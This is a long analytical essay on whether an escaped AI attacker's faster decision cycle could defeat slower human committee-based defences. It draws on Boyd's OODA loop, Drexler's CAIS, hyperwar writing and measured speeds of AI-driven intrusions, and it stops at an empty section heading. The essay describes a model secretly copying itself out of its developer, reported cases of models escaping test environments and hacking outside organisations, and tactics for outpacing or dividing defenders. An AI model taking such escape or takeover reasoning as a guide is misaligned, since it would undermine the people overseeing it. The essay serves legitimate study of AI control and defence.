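# Decision speed in a conflict between an AI attacker and human committees

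## The tempo argument against human-led defence

The tempo argument holds that an AI system that turned hostile would notice, decide and act so much faster than human institutions that it would defeat human defenders even if they had more people, money and computing power. Its central idea comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) applies this framework to AI agents. In the wider debate over how to keep advanced AI under control, the argument matters most to people who hope to stay safe by using powerful AI as a tool while keeping the important decisions in human hands. If speed determines who wins such conflicts, they must either hand those decisions to machines or expect to lose.

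*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a language model working on automated AI research concludes that its task is against its interest and secretly sends copies of itself over the internet. The developers find out, several alarmed employees inform the public, and commentators begin to talk of a war against a network of rogue copies.

Suppose the defenders try to respond. The developer can switch off its own machines but not anyone else's. Cloud companies own most of the computers on which the copies run, and each company wants its lawyers to approve before it cuts off paying customers. Governments can order a network offline, but the copies are in a dozen countries, and each ministry wants to hear from its own experts first. Together, the defenders control far more computing power than the copies have stolen, but they can use little of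 it until several of them agree. The copies don't need anyone's agreement, so one that loses its server may be running on another within five minutes.

Parts of this scenario have already happened on a small scale. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), OpenAI indicated on July 22, 2026 that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face without human direction. Anthropic then examined its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. These incidents began as tests and fell far short of a campaign by escaped copies of a model.

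A decision cycle is one full pass from noticing something to acting on it. Tempo is how fast one side completes effective decision cycles compared with its opponent. A cycle based on a false picture of events is not effective, however quick it is. The speed ratio is the defender's time for a given step divided by the attacker's time for a comparable step. In a hypothetical case where a defender needs six hours to decide whether to cut off a network and the attacker needs ten minutes to decide on its next target, the ratio for that step is 36.

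A unified attacker is an AI system, or a group of copies, that pursues one plan without bargaining among its parts. In a committee-based defence, several people or institutions must agree before taking important action. The committee could be a company's crisis team, a cabinet or an alliance of states. They may have excellent AI tools, as long as the members make the decision.

### Drexler's well-prepared world

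The most developed case for defending ourselves with AI tools under human direction comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report disputes the standard picture of AI risk, in which researchers build a single general-purpose agent, the agent improves itself until it far exceeds human ability (becoming "superintelligent"), and people then confront it with nothing comparable of their own.

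Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), consists of bounded services, which are AI systems that perform set tasks on request and pursue no open-ended goals. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk that previewed his report of the same title, described such systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His favourite example is translation. A translation system might do better work if it had superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human psychology, but it would still only turn one text into another. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents in an ordinary sense because they plan and act in the world, but their tasks would have limits.

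The collection of services is general because one of its services is developing new ones. It can build whatever it lacks, so no single system has to be able to do everything. Drexler also expected AI research itself to be automated task by task. People could therefore have superintelligent-level help before anyone builds a superintelligent agent, and his case for defence depends on the help coming first.

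Drexler's short chapter on agents that do not share human values bears most directly on conflict. He argues that a well-prepared world with extensive security resources at a superintelligent level "need not be vulnerable to subsequent takeover by superintelligent agents". He gives four reasons. Powerful services can come before powerful agents; people can use those services to make the world harder to attack; they can do so while no capable enemy opposes them; and defences built under those conditions can constrain a dangerous agent when one appears.

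In the preparation Drexler describes, AI systems would first play attacker and defender against each other in design exercises. The simulations' rules would favour the attacker, but the defender would have far more resources. People would then deploy the defences that survived, with more physical and computational resources than the exercises had shown to be necessary. Surveillance of physical activity would put an upper limit on estimates of what any untrusted actor could do, and security services would act on those estimates with a margin to spare. Much of this plan depends on the defenders' greater resources. In a related passage, Drexler writes that defenders could have arbitrarily large advantages in resources for planning, gathering intelligence and acting against threats.

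Drexler also argues that an AI system's strength must be judged relative to its opponents'. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to establish the standard picture, had listed "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, that might let an AI system take control. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so a brilliant agent has none if the world's security services are equally capable. In the talk, Drexler said he thought an intelligent system would not recommend trying to take over the world, because any such plan includes overthrowing the government of China, presumably at the first attempt, against surveillance and AI of unknown quality.

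Drexler expected machines to control fast tactical actions, as they already do in launching defensive missiles, and people to choose among strategies at a human pace, so a committee would not have to approve every move. Whether that human check slows the defence is disputed.

The claim holds only if the preparation has taken place, and Drexler called his account an abstract sketch that set aside how governments and publics would come to carry it out. The technology has also changed since then. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) points out that he wrote just before the rise of foundation models, single general models that developers adapt to many uses, although he did foresee millions of AIs rather than one huge unified system.

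In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler (2026) still has competing models draft plans, people with AI advisers choose among them, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and other systems monitor the results. He also still expects AI to make it possible to deploy defensive systems rapidly, on a scale that would make attack pointless. He says the outcome of a conflict between AI systems remains deeply uncertain. He uses that uncertainty to warn states against racing for dominance, but it is also a reason to be less confident in the defence.

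### Leventov's objection

In 2023 Drexler renamed the arrangement "open agencies", in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. He contrasted these with "opaque, unitary agents". Later that year, revisiting his 2019 report, he wrote that he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer, and he attributed the debate's focus on them to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

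Commenting on that update, Roman Leventov argued that people will build unitary agents anyway, because such agents will be economically attractive and later useful for military and political ends. He and some others therefore want trustworthy "guardian" agents that are also unitary and can complete the OODA loop as quickly as a rogue agent. An open agency would take longer to complete each loop.

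The short comment doesn't estimate how much longer a pass would take, and Leventov allowed that people could debate how much the delay matters to the balance between attack and defence. Another commenter replied that everything depended on this, and that armed forces would in practice use AI in limited and clearly separated roles, because a monolithic system that kept modifying itself would fail acceptance testing. The response was that what mattered was holding the full operational picture in one place and deciding from there, not self-modification. According to this response, a unitary agent would then have both low delay and coherence, meaning that its actions on different fronts and at different times would fit together. The response also conceded that a slower defender would suffer no handicap in psychological warfare, because it unfolds slowly.

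Richard Ngo had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier without relying on speed in combat. Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate parts, and that a system confined to roles and connections humans can understand will lose out to one that learns its own internal structure. Ngo therefore expected unified agents to eventually overtake a collection of services. Ngo also expected pressure to remove people for the sake of efficiency, and argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that the resulting consolidation, under a goal such as maximising shareholder value, would be dangerous. Ngo was writing about competition over years, whereas Leventov was concerned with delay during a conflict.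 A defender under attack would have the same reason to remove people, but it would be more urgent.

### The argument in four premises

Leventov did not lay the objection out formally. Written in full, the tempo argument has four premises:

1. The side with the faster decision cycle gains an advantage, and the advantage accumulates from one cycle to the next.
2. A unified AI attacker completes its cycles far faster than a committee-based defence.
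3. Committees cannot close the gap, even with powerful AI tools.
4. Completed cycles settle the contest before the defenders' greater resources count.

The conclusion is that the attacker wins although it is poorer.

A faster attacker's advantage accumulates only if each cycle it completes leaves the defenders worse placed for their next one, for instance because they are still deciding about a situation that has already changed. Zager and Zager's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* quotes David Shipley, a security executive, who says that the side going through the loop gets faster, while opponents who react to it get slower at completing their own.

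The attacker's final size depends heavily on whether its gains compound. An attacker that starts with 100 computers and completes 36 cycles ends with 460 if each cycle adds ten computers, but about 3,100 if each cycle adds 10% to its current total. A rich defender can tolerate steady losses for a long time, so the tempo argument holds only if the attacker's growth is closer to the compounding case.

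The tempo argument holds only if the attacker is far faster over the whole cycle, including the time it spends waiting for outside events. Suppose the defenders take two hours over each cycle, all of it spent deciding, while the attacker decides in one minute but then waits 59 minutes for an employee to open an email. The attacker is 120 times as fast at deciding, but only twice as fast over the full cycle. Copies of the attacker running on many servers must also follow one plan without lengthy consultation, or consultation will slow them down too. And their picture of events has to be accurate enough for the fast cycles to be effective.

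Whether committees can catch up depends on how they spend their time. AI tools might eliminate almost all the work of collecting evidence and drafting options, but the people involved would still have to read the result, trust it, settle their differences and accept responsibility for what follows. The premise that committees can't catch up is true only if neither money nor better tools can shorten those remaining steps very much, and the defenders could not have reached the necessary agreements before the attack began.

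The defenders' resources help only if they can act before the attacker finishes. If the attacker's plan takes N cycles of length a, and the defenders need time D for their first effective action, the attacker finishes unopposed when N × a is less than D, or equivalently when N is less than the full-cycle speed ratio, D/a. At a ratio of 36, a plan of 20 cycles finishes before the defenders' first action. A plan of 500 cycles gives them time for thirteen actions, each backed by all their resources. The attacker therefore needs either a short route to an outcome the defenders cannot reverse or a lead that grows quickly enough to make those thirteen actions useless.

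The tempo argument also assumes that the defenders' wealth does nothing until somebody decides how to use it, which is not true of all forms of wealth. Drexler observed that practical operating systems can already come with mathematically proved security guarantees. These guarantees work from the first minute of an attack without a committee meeting. His well-prepared world would contain many such defences, so the tempo argument applies there only if they are too few or the attacker can find a way around them.

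## Boyd's decision cycle and the idea of hyperwar

The first premise of the tempo argument is that the side with the faster decision cycle gains an advantage that accumulates. This idea began as an observation about fighter aircraft. Boyd flew in the Korean War and taught at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, reproduces many of Boyd's charts and traces the idea to three cases: American F-86 fighters against Soviet-built MiG-15s over Korea, the Israeli commando raid on Entebbe in 1976, and the German invasion of France in 1940. Boyd thought that in each case one side could change what it was doing before the other could adjust. He called such changes "fast transients". A fighter that is good at them lets its pilot switch from one manoeuvre to the next sooner than the opponent can follow, even if its top speed is no higher.

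Boyd turned this into a general theory of conflict in *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing that grew to 185 slides by 1986. He argued that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. His reason was mainly psychological. Rapid changes make an attacker look ambiguous, so the adversary cannot form an accurate mental picture of what is happening and falls into confusion and disorder.

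### Four steps, and the one that governs the others

An engineer defending a company's network, for example, observes alarms, logs and complaints from staff. She then orients, using her experience and assumptions to interpret what she sees. An intruder may have stolen a password, or a software update may have gone wrong. She decides to block an account and acts by blocking it. The situation changes, and she starts observing again.

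Boyd's later diagram of the loop shows orientation shaping the other steps, whereas a circle of four equal steps suggests that the way to improve is to speed up each one. The diagram appears in a four-slide briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 1995). Its orientation step combines what a person brings to a situation with what the situation supplies: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Two arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action, and results from the later steps feed back into observation. Boyd added a note that "orientation shapes observation, shapes decision, shapes action", and that feedback shapes orientation in turn.

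A bad orientation therefore leads to errors in more than one step. If the engineer assumes that the odd traffic on her network is a backup job, she won't open the logs that would prove her wrong, and she will base every later decision on the same mistake.

The arrow from orientation to action also matters because it skips the decision step. A pilot who recognises a situation turns the aircraft without weighing options, and a team whose members share an understanding of events can do something similar. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* bases its philosophy of command on this idea. Subordinates learn what their commander wants to achieve, act without waiting for permission, and report what they have done. A committee cannot easily skip the decision step, because its purpose is to make the decision explicit and get everyone to agree to it.

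### How a reply goes stale

Suppose a company's crisis team learns at 9 a.m. that an intruder is on server A, and agrees at 7 p.m. to disconnect it. If the intruder moved to server B at 10 a.m., the order is nine hours out of date. Disconnecting server A may even do harm, since the company loses a working machine and the team believes it has dealt with the problem.

William Lind's *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* (1985) explains that by the time the slower side acts, the faster side is already doing something else. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, describes a variant in which the slower side notices the change and has to observe, orient and decide again, so it never acts. The change can also come from something other than the enemy. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, from a US defence research institute, points out that beliefs, relationships and flows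 of information keep changing regardless of how fast a command system completes its cycles.

The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* states the theory in its strongest form. A note credits Boyd with the claim that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage "that increases with each cycle", as the enemy's reactions become slower by comparison, and so less effective, until events overwhelm him. The main text describes enemy reactions that come "increasingly late" and names panic and paralysis as the ultimate goal.

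How much an attacker gains from speed depends on how likely its moves are to make the defenders' planned reply useless, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker makes one move every ten minutes and the defenders take ten hours to prepare a reply, so that the attacker makes sixty moves in that time. If each move independently has a 5% chance of making the reply useless, the reply survives with probability 0.95^60, or about 5%. The defenders would need about 22 attempts on average to produce one effective reply, which would take about nine days. If the attacker moves at the same speed but each move has only a 0.5% chance of making the reply useless, the reply survives with probability 0.995^60, or about 74%, and the defenders will probably succeed on their first attempt.

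A reply survives n moves with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single move spoils it. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), so the result depends on p multiplied by n, and speed matters only to the extent that moves are likely to spoil the reply. If the defenders in the first case cut their reply time from ten hours to one, only six moves pass and the reply again survives about 74% of the time. They would gain almost exactly as much by choosing a reply that each move was a tenth as likely to spoil.

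How easily the attacker's moves spoil the defenders' replies depends largely on what the defenders are trying to do. An order to disconnect one server fails as soon as the intruder leaves it. An order to cut the power to the whole building works wherever in the building the intruder has gone, although the company also loses all its other machines there. Assuming that the moves are independent can also understate or overstate the attacker's chances. A clever attacker would choose moves that spoil the replies it expects, which raises p. But sixty moves between servers in the same building give it far fewer than sixty separate chances of escaping a power cut.

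In the calculation so far, the attacker's advantage does not grow, because every reply faces the same odds. Suppose instead that each failed reply adds an hour to the next, because committee members want more checks after a mistake. The tenth reply then takes 19 hours, 114 moves pass while the defenders prepare it, and its chance of surviving falls to about 0.3%.

In a 1987 briefing, Boyd listed what an adversary should suffer: uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. Price reads the list as a scale, on which each condition takes longer to recover from than the last and leads to the next unless something interrupts it. Even uncertainty and doubt, at the mild end, slow orientation. Boyd also advised striking at the connections between an enemy's parts, so that the parts stop cooperating. That is worrying for a committee-based defence, which can't act without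 such connections. An attacker might delay two ministries more by making them distrust each other's reports than by doubling its own speed.

The arithmetic is much more certain than the claim that organisations slide down the scale in this way. Boyd drew his evidence from military history, and his own tables list failed fast-moving campaigns beside successful ones. Richards puts the chain from getting inside an opponent's loop to panic on a single slide, then asks his audience whether it agrees with their experience. Organisations can also learn from failure. A crisis team whose first order came too late might choose a broader order next time or send fewer questions to the lawyers, and the attacker's advantage would then shrink from cycle to cycle.

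### Learning and timing

Many admirers of Boyd think the emphasis on speed gets him wrong. The best known of these critics is Frans Osinga, who studies Boyd's thought in detail in *Science, Strategy and War*. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* quotes the book at length, because the security specialist Richard Bejtlich, who wrote the post, had grown tired of vendors who invoked Boyd to sell faster products. Osinga calls speed the first misconception about the loop. He concedes that Boyd often recommended going through it faster than the opponent, but argues that Boyd's larger theme was the ability to learn and adapt, and to deny that ability to the enemy. Someone who reacts very quickly but is still surprised every time has learned nothing, because their orientation has not changed.

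This view has support inside the Marine Corps, despite the wording of *Warfighting*. In the thesis *Shaping and Adapting*, Tremblay, a Marine major, argues that a common misunderstanding oversimplifies Boyd's ideas. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* defends Boyd on the same ground, that he valued tempo relative to the opponent and not just acting faster.

Extending the earlier illustration shows how much Osinga's point matters. The defenders there found out that a reply was useless only after spending ten hours on it. Suppose instead that they notice at once whenever a move has spoiled their plan, and start again from nothing. Each plan still needs ten undisturbed hours, but they no longer waste time finishing spoiled plans. With a 5% chance of spoilage per move, the average wait for a run of sixty harmless moves is (0.95^−60 − 1)/0.05, or about 414 moves.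 That is 69 hours, compared with about 217 before. Better observation and orientation have cut the delay by about two-thirds, even though planning is no faster.

Osinga's correction applies to the attacker too. An AI system that mistakes a decoy for a valuable server can attack it sixty times before the defenders finish their meeting and be no better off. But an attacker that makes sixty moves to the defenders' one also gets sixty results to learn from, so it should have the better orientation unless it learns badly or the results arrive slowly. Osinga's argument refutes the claim that speed alone wins, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that tempo favors an attacker that is both fast and observant.

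Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, puts more weight on rhythm. His article *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) divides tempo into speed and timing and borrows an idea from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A boxer who throws a jab followed by a cross is easiest to catch off balance in the instant between the two punches, called the half-beat. A fighter can exploit it by moving slowly until the opponent has adapted and then accelerating. The fighter can also attack at a normal pace, wait for the opponent to commit to a response, and delay the final blow until he is out of position. Luft objects that racing through the loop detaches a fighter's decisions from what the opponent is doing. A fighter who has poor information or a mistaken orientation will only take the wrong action sooner by speeding up.

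Luft is surely right that the fastest combatant does not always win, but speed makes good timing easier. An attacker that can move every ten minutes can also wait ten hours for the right moment, while a defender who needs ten hours cannot choose to go faster. Luft himself says that exploiting an opening requires quick perception, thought and execution.

Timing helps the slower side most when that side can prepare a move in advance and then carry it out quickly. A crisis team might take ten hours to list accounts, servers and connections, and then cut them all off within a minute. The intruder has those ten hours to spoil the plan, but if the team has kept it secret, the intruder doesn't know what to spoil. Once the plan begins, the intruder has almost no time to respond. The intruder can still harm the defenders during the ten hours, and in some attacks that harm would be too great.

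The Marine Corps also observes that armies cannot sustain a high speed indefinitely, so combat alternates between fast and slow periods. Slower human defenders can normally hope for these lulls. Software does not get tired, so an AI attacker would pause only when it ran out of computing power, stolen passwords, useful things to do or something else it needed.

### From a duel to a war

Cavanaugh (2021), a US Army lieutenant colonel, argues in *The Weakness of OODA* that speed wins fights but not wars. He gives the example of the fastest and cleverest mosquito in the world, which would make no difference to anyone because it is too small. Autocracies such as North Korea can act without waiting for "plodding persuasional politics", yet they don't get whatever they want, as they would if speed settled matters. Cavanaugh also describes a second opponent, meaning the other enemies that a rapid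 victory over the first may bring in, as Napoleon's victories united much of Europe against France.

The mosquito is a good counterexample to the claim that speed makes size irrelevant, but it applies less well to an attacker that can use its speed to grow. A program that has taken over one server can use it to take over the next, and the tempo argument has always relied on this kind of growth.

North Korea's case fits the stale-reply calculation rather well. The regime can move first, and perhaps several times, before its opponents have agreed on a response. But few of those moves make the response useless. American forces and South Korean industry would still be there afterwards, so the slower side's reply has a low chance of going stale. An AI attacker would gain more than North Korea from the same lead if its moves could disable the defenders' means of replying, for example by breaking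 into their communication systems.

The second opponent is a more serious problem for the attacker. A company might fight an escaped AI system alone, but each visible success would give another government or cloud provider a reason to join the fight. The attacker would have to conquer faster than an alliance could form, or stay hidden until an alliance no longer mattered. Staying hidden usually means moving slowly, which gives up part of its speed advantage.

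Owen Daniels wrote *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated organisation in Germany. Daniels doubts that the loop applies far beyond its original setting, in which two pilots with similar aircraft and limited information faced each other. A military organisation contains many people, each in their own loop, and these loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. Errors can occur at each connection between them. If the first observations are false, speeding up the loops that depend on them makes matters worse. Daniels adds that people who talk of outpacing an adversary's loop tend to assume that the adversary reasons as they do and sees the same things.

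Some of his technical doubts are out of date, particularly those about the reliability of image recognition. His doubt about scale applies however good the AI is. It suggests that any single speed ratio, including the figure of sixty moves per reply, describes a real defence poorly. In the same company, a filter may block a suspicious message in milliseconds, an engineer may close an account in five minutes, and the board may need two days to approve shutting down a factory. An attacker that moves every ten minutes is far faster than the board but slower than the engineer and the filter. Its advantage over the board is decisive only if the outcome depends on things that only the board can do.

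Not everyone agrees that the loop fails to scale. The strategic theorist Colin Gray, whom *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* quotes, thought it deserved to be called a grand theory even though it might look too humble for the title. The two views may conflict less than they appear to. The loop does describe a cabinet, which observes, orients, decides and acts, but the prediction that whoever completes the loop faster will win doesn't automatically carry over from the cockpit.

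### Hyperwar

In 2017 the retired Marine Corps general John Allen and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, carried the idea of a faster loop to its extreme in *On Hyperwar*, an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop (quoted in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, 2021). Each cycle then takes almost no time. During the Second World War, people had used the word for a conflict with many simultaneous theatres. Allen and Husain kept the sense of many things happening at once and added speed.

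In an extract from their later book *Hyperwar*, Husain and Allen describe people giving broad instructions while machines plan, carry out the plan, adapt it and make thousands of decisions without further instruction. They expect several advantages. A force could copy its software, so it would never run short of decision-makers, and they would not get tired. Machines need energy and ammunition but not food, clothing or medical evacuation. A large group of sensors and weapons could gather, strike and disperse in close coordination.

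The last of these supports an argument about how a small force can beat a large one. An attacker only needs to be stronger than the enemy at one place, for as long as the fight there lasts. If 100 attackers face 1,000 defenders spread evenly over 20 sites, they outnumber the 50 defenders at any one site by two to one. If they can finish there before help arrives, and then do the same at each following site, the defenders never get to use their greater total numbers. Husain and Allen say that such repeated strikes could neutralise a much larger force and would often "dislocate" it psychologically as well. The argument depends heavily on reinforcements being late each time. It also assumes that the attackers lose few of their own, since 60 survivors would only slightly outnumber the 50 defenders at the next site.

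Husain described some scenarios to C4ISRNET in August 2017. A war between comparable powers might open with a cyberattack that machines start and control. Swarms of small autonomous boats and aircraft, together with AI-guided missiles, might threaten an aircraft carrier that most countries could not previously challenge. An old fighter with its cockpit removed might beat a newer one because it could make turns that no pilot could tolerate. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the two men imagined small, wealthy states sending almost unmanned fleets to distant coasts.

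*AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), a talk to a US Defense Department programme, contains the clearest prediction of collapse. Allen said that rapid movement through the loop would force America's opponents to shrink their own loop to zero, leading to their moral collapse, in the military sense of a loss of will and cohesion. The reasoning is close to Boyd's: an opponent who has to respond instantly has no time to orient. Allen warned that the same could happen to the United States if it adopted the technology late, because it would decide and adapt more slowly and be easier to surprise.

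Husain and Allen's evidence consisted mostly of vignettes, short fictional scenarios that SparkCognition used to think through future battles, supported by comparisons with earlier revolutions in warfare such as the rifled musket. A vignette can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. Neither man was disinterested, since Husain ran a company that sold AI and Allen sat on its board. The real attack they discussed in 2018, in which thirteen drones flew at a Russian airbase in Syria, failed against ordinary anti-aircraft guns and electronic jamming. They asked what would have happened with more drones and better coordination, which is a reasonable question but not evidence of collapse.

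Later events have given more support to other parts of the forecast. The American Security Project reports that an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. But a duel provides little evidence about whether an outpaced army or government would collapse.

Allen and Husain argued that population would matter less in hyperwar, because machines would do the fighting, but they still expected wealth to matter. In the 2018 article, the ability to attract talent, acquire technology and invest in equipment remains "a huge factor", which is why the small states they expected to gain were rich ones. The theory gives only limited support to the idea that a hostile AI system could use speed to overcome richer opponents, because it treats speed as something that money buys.

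Critics have objected more to the removal of people than to the lack of evidence. *Warfighting* describes a military decision as more than "a mathematical computation", because it requires awareness of the situation and the creativity to find a practical answer. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* cites that passage to argue against removing people from command. The passage becomes a weaker objection to machines as they improve at both. Husain did not want to remove people everywhere. He told C4ISRNET that people would still choose whether to begin a war, and that victory would depend on keeping enough human control for safety without leaving a force vulnerable to enemies with faster decision loops.

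### When both sides are automated

Hyperwar and the tempo argument are often mentioned together, but in a fully developed hyperwar both sides have taken people out of the decision loop, while the tempo argument mainly concerns conflicts in which only the attacker has.

If both sides in the earlier illustration move once a second, events unfold 600 times as fast as they did when the attacker moved every ten minutes, but only one move passes before each reply. If each move has a 5% chance of spoiling the reply, the reply survives 95% of the time. The Marine Corps stresses that relative speed is what counts in war. When both sides are equally fast, neither has a time advantage, and the outcome again depends on the number of machines, the quality of the software and the depth of the reserves. Allen's prediction of collapse therefore applies to a period of transition, when only one side has automated.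 Human committees facing an AI attacker would be the side that has not automated for as long as they kept every important decision to themselves.

Two automated sides risk losing control of the conflict. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, in which machine decisions made the crisis escalate sooner and weakened deterrence. The machines were also worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. In a crisis like that, a pause for human thought gives each government time to find out that the other did not mean to start a war. But if a hostile AI system is using every minute to spread, the defenders may lose the network during the same pause.

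Defenders may not know whether they are fighting an AI system or a state. An escaped AI system working from stolen servers in a dozen countries would at first look rather like an attack by one or more of those countries. Striking back at machine speed could then start a fight between states. The case for matching the attacker's speed is therefore stronger for actions on the defenders' own machines, such as disconnecting a server, than for actions on anyone else's.

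### Acting on predictions

In *Untying the OODA Loop*, a proposal from the US Army War College, White (2026) suggests that the loop is already giving way to a faster process, in three stages. First, systems merge observation and orientation into a single step of recognition. The F-35 fighter, for instance, combines data from its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, systems begin to anticipate an opponent's moves. In a US research programme, AI-controlled X-62A aircraft flew against human pilots and positioned themselves for manoeuvres the humans had not yet made. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", there is no separate decision. The system predicts what will happen, attaches a confidence score to the prediction, and acts if the score passes a threshold that a person has set beforehand.

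He finds it in a few existing systems with narrow tasks. The Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome calculate where an incoming weapon will be and fire at that point. Some cheap Ukrainian attack drones complete their final approach on their own when jamming cuts off the operator. The human commander still has authority, but exercises it by authorising actions before the fight.

White argues that this changes the purpose of speed. In Boyd's account, a side wins by completing its cycles faster than the enemy. A predict-act system is meant to close off the enemy's options before he uses them. It removes most of the moves that would otherwise occur between the decision and the action and make a reply stale, but the reply can fail if the prediction is wrong. If the predictions in the earlier example were right 80% of the time, the defenders' replies would work 80% of the time, compared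 with 5% for a committee that took ten hours.

That comparison assumes an attacker who does not know about the system. An attacker who does can feed it false signals to make it act when and where he wants, a danger White takes seriously. White also notes that systems trained on past data do poorly with events unlike that data, and that a resourceful enemy will look for such events. His third worry is what he calls an "algorithmic flash war". He compares it to May 6, 2010, when, by his account, competing trading programs erased about a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. In the military version, a faulty sensor leads one side's system to predict an attack and pre-empt it. The other side's system reacts, and the exchange is under way before any leader knows of it.

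White proposes that systems default to a defensive posture or silent standby under uncertainty. Commanders would demand near-certainty before a system acted in an ambiguous crisis, but accept less certainty when defending against an attack already in progress. Special teams would try to fool their own side's AI before an enemy did. At random times, staff would have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand so that they kept the ability to do it.

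A reader who replied to White thought that these measures missed what Boyd had cared about most. In this reader's view, the fused picture on a pilot's visor improves observation, not orientation, so merging the two steps may bypass orientation rather than speed it up. The confidence score has a similar weakness. It reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled on months or years earlier, and a system can be very confident because it has never encountered an enemy like the current one. White concedes much of this when he writes that such a system predicts what will happen "without necessarily understanding why". Defenders facing a new kind of AI attacker may have data only from past attacks by human intruders. The predictions would then be least reliable in the opening hours, when a committee is also slowest.

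## How much faster an AI attacker acts

The second premise of the tempo argument is that a unified AI attacker completes its decision cycles far faster than a committee-based defence does. Security companies have published many measurements of attackers' speed, most of them in 2026, and the times range from a seventh of a second to sixteen days. The range is so wide because some measurements cover a single reaction, while others cover an hour of commands, one stage of an attack or a whole campaign. An attacker can be a hundred times as fast as a person at a single reaction but only a few times as fast over a campaign.

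Nearly all the available baselines are for human attackers, not defenders, so the ratios below compare an AI attacker with people doing the same work at a keyboard. They apply fairly well to security engineers, who do similar work, but poorly to boards and cabinets, whose delays have other causes.

### Single reactions

The fastest reaction on record was to a decoy server run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The server was part of MadPot, a network of decoys that AWS uses to attract intruders and record what they do. It looked like a server that connects AI models to outside tools, and it offered fake tools that appeared to fetch cloud passwords. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a visitor asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, identified the one that returned passwords. Within ten seconds,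 it had tested the passwords and opened a second connection.

AWS's researchers argued that a person would have needed far longer than the visitor to understand unfamiliar tools. The difference depends on the length of the tools' descriptions. If they ran to 200 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would have needed 50 seconds to read them, about 140 times as long as the visitor took.

The AI carried out 94 actions in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, an average of one every eight seconds, which is more than twenty times as long as its quickest decision took. It set up scheduled jobs that would let it back in, mapped the storage and user accounts, and tried five different ways of moving fake data out, switching whenever one failed.

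According to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told a conference in September that the intruder was an AI agent "completing a full cyber attack". But in December AWS claimed only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent, and Faisal notes that AWS admitted a well-written script could be as fast. "Full" also overstates the attack, because AWS had left the passwords where an intruder would find them and nobody was trying to throw the intruder out. The attack's time of 12 minutes and 42 seconds is therefore a lower limit for a similar attack on a real company.

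### Commands per hour

Adam Meyers, who runs the intelligence division of the security company CrowdStrike, told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents issue about 1,500. That is about 42 times as many if "dozens" means 36, 63 times if it means 24, and 25 times if it means 60.

*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports an interview in which Meyers described an agent working for a group that CrowdStrike calls Vault Panda. CrowdStrike watched the agent issue 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about 32 times the rate of a person issuing 36 an hour. The visitor to Amazon's decoy managed about 440 actions an hour, which is 12 times the same baseline if an "action" in Amazon's count is roughly a command in CrowdStrike's. On that assumption, the hourly rates of these two AI-driven attacks differ by a factor of about 2.6.

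A count of commands can also exaggerate the number of decisions. The title of Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* refers to 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds. No language model processes 56 replies and generates 56 further requests in that time, so an ordinary program must have sent them as a batch, which counts as one action in the decision cycle. Human attackers have had such programs for decades.

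A high command rate also doesn't guarantee progress. An agent that issues commands forty times as fast as a person, but needs four times as many to reach the same result, is only ten times as fast overall. Meyers says the quality of the agents' commands is "pretty high", and the visitor to the decoy made no syntax errors, but a command with correct syntax can still do nothing to advance the attack.

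### One stage of an attack

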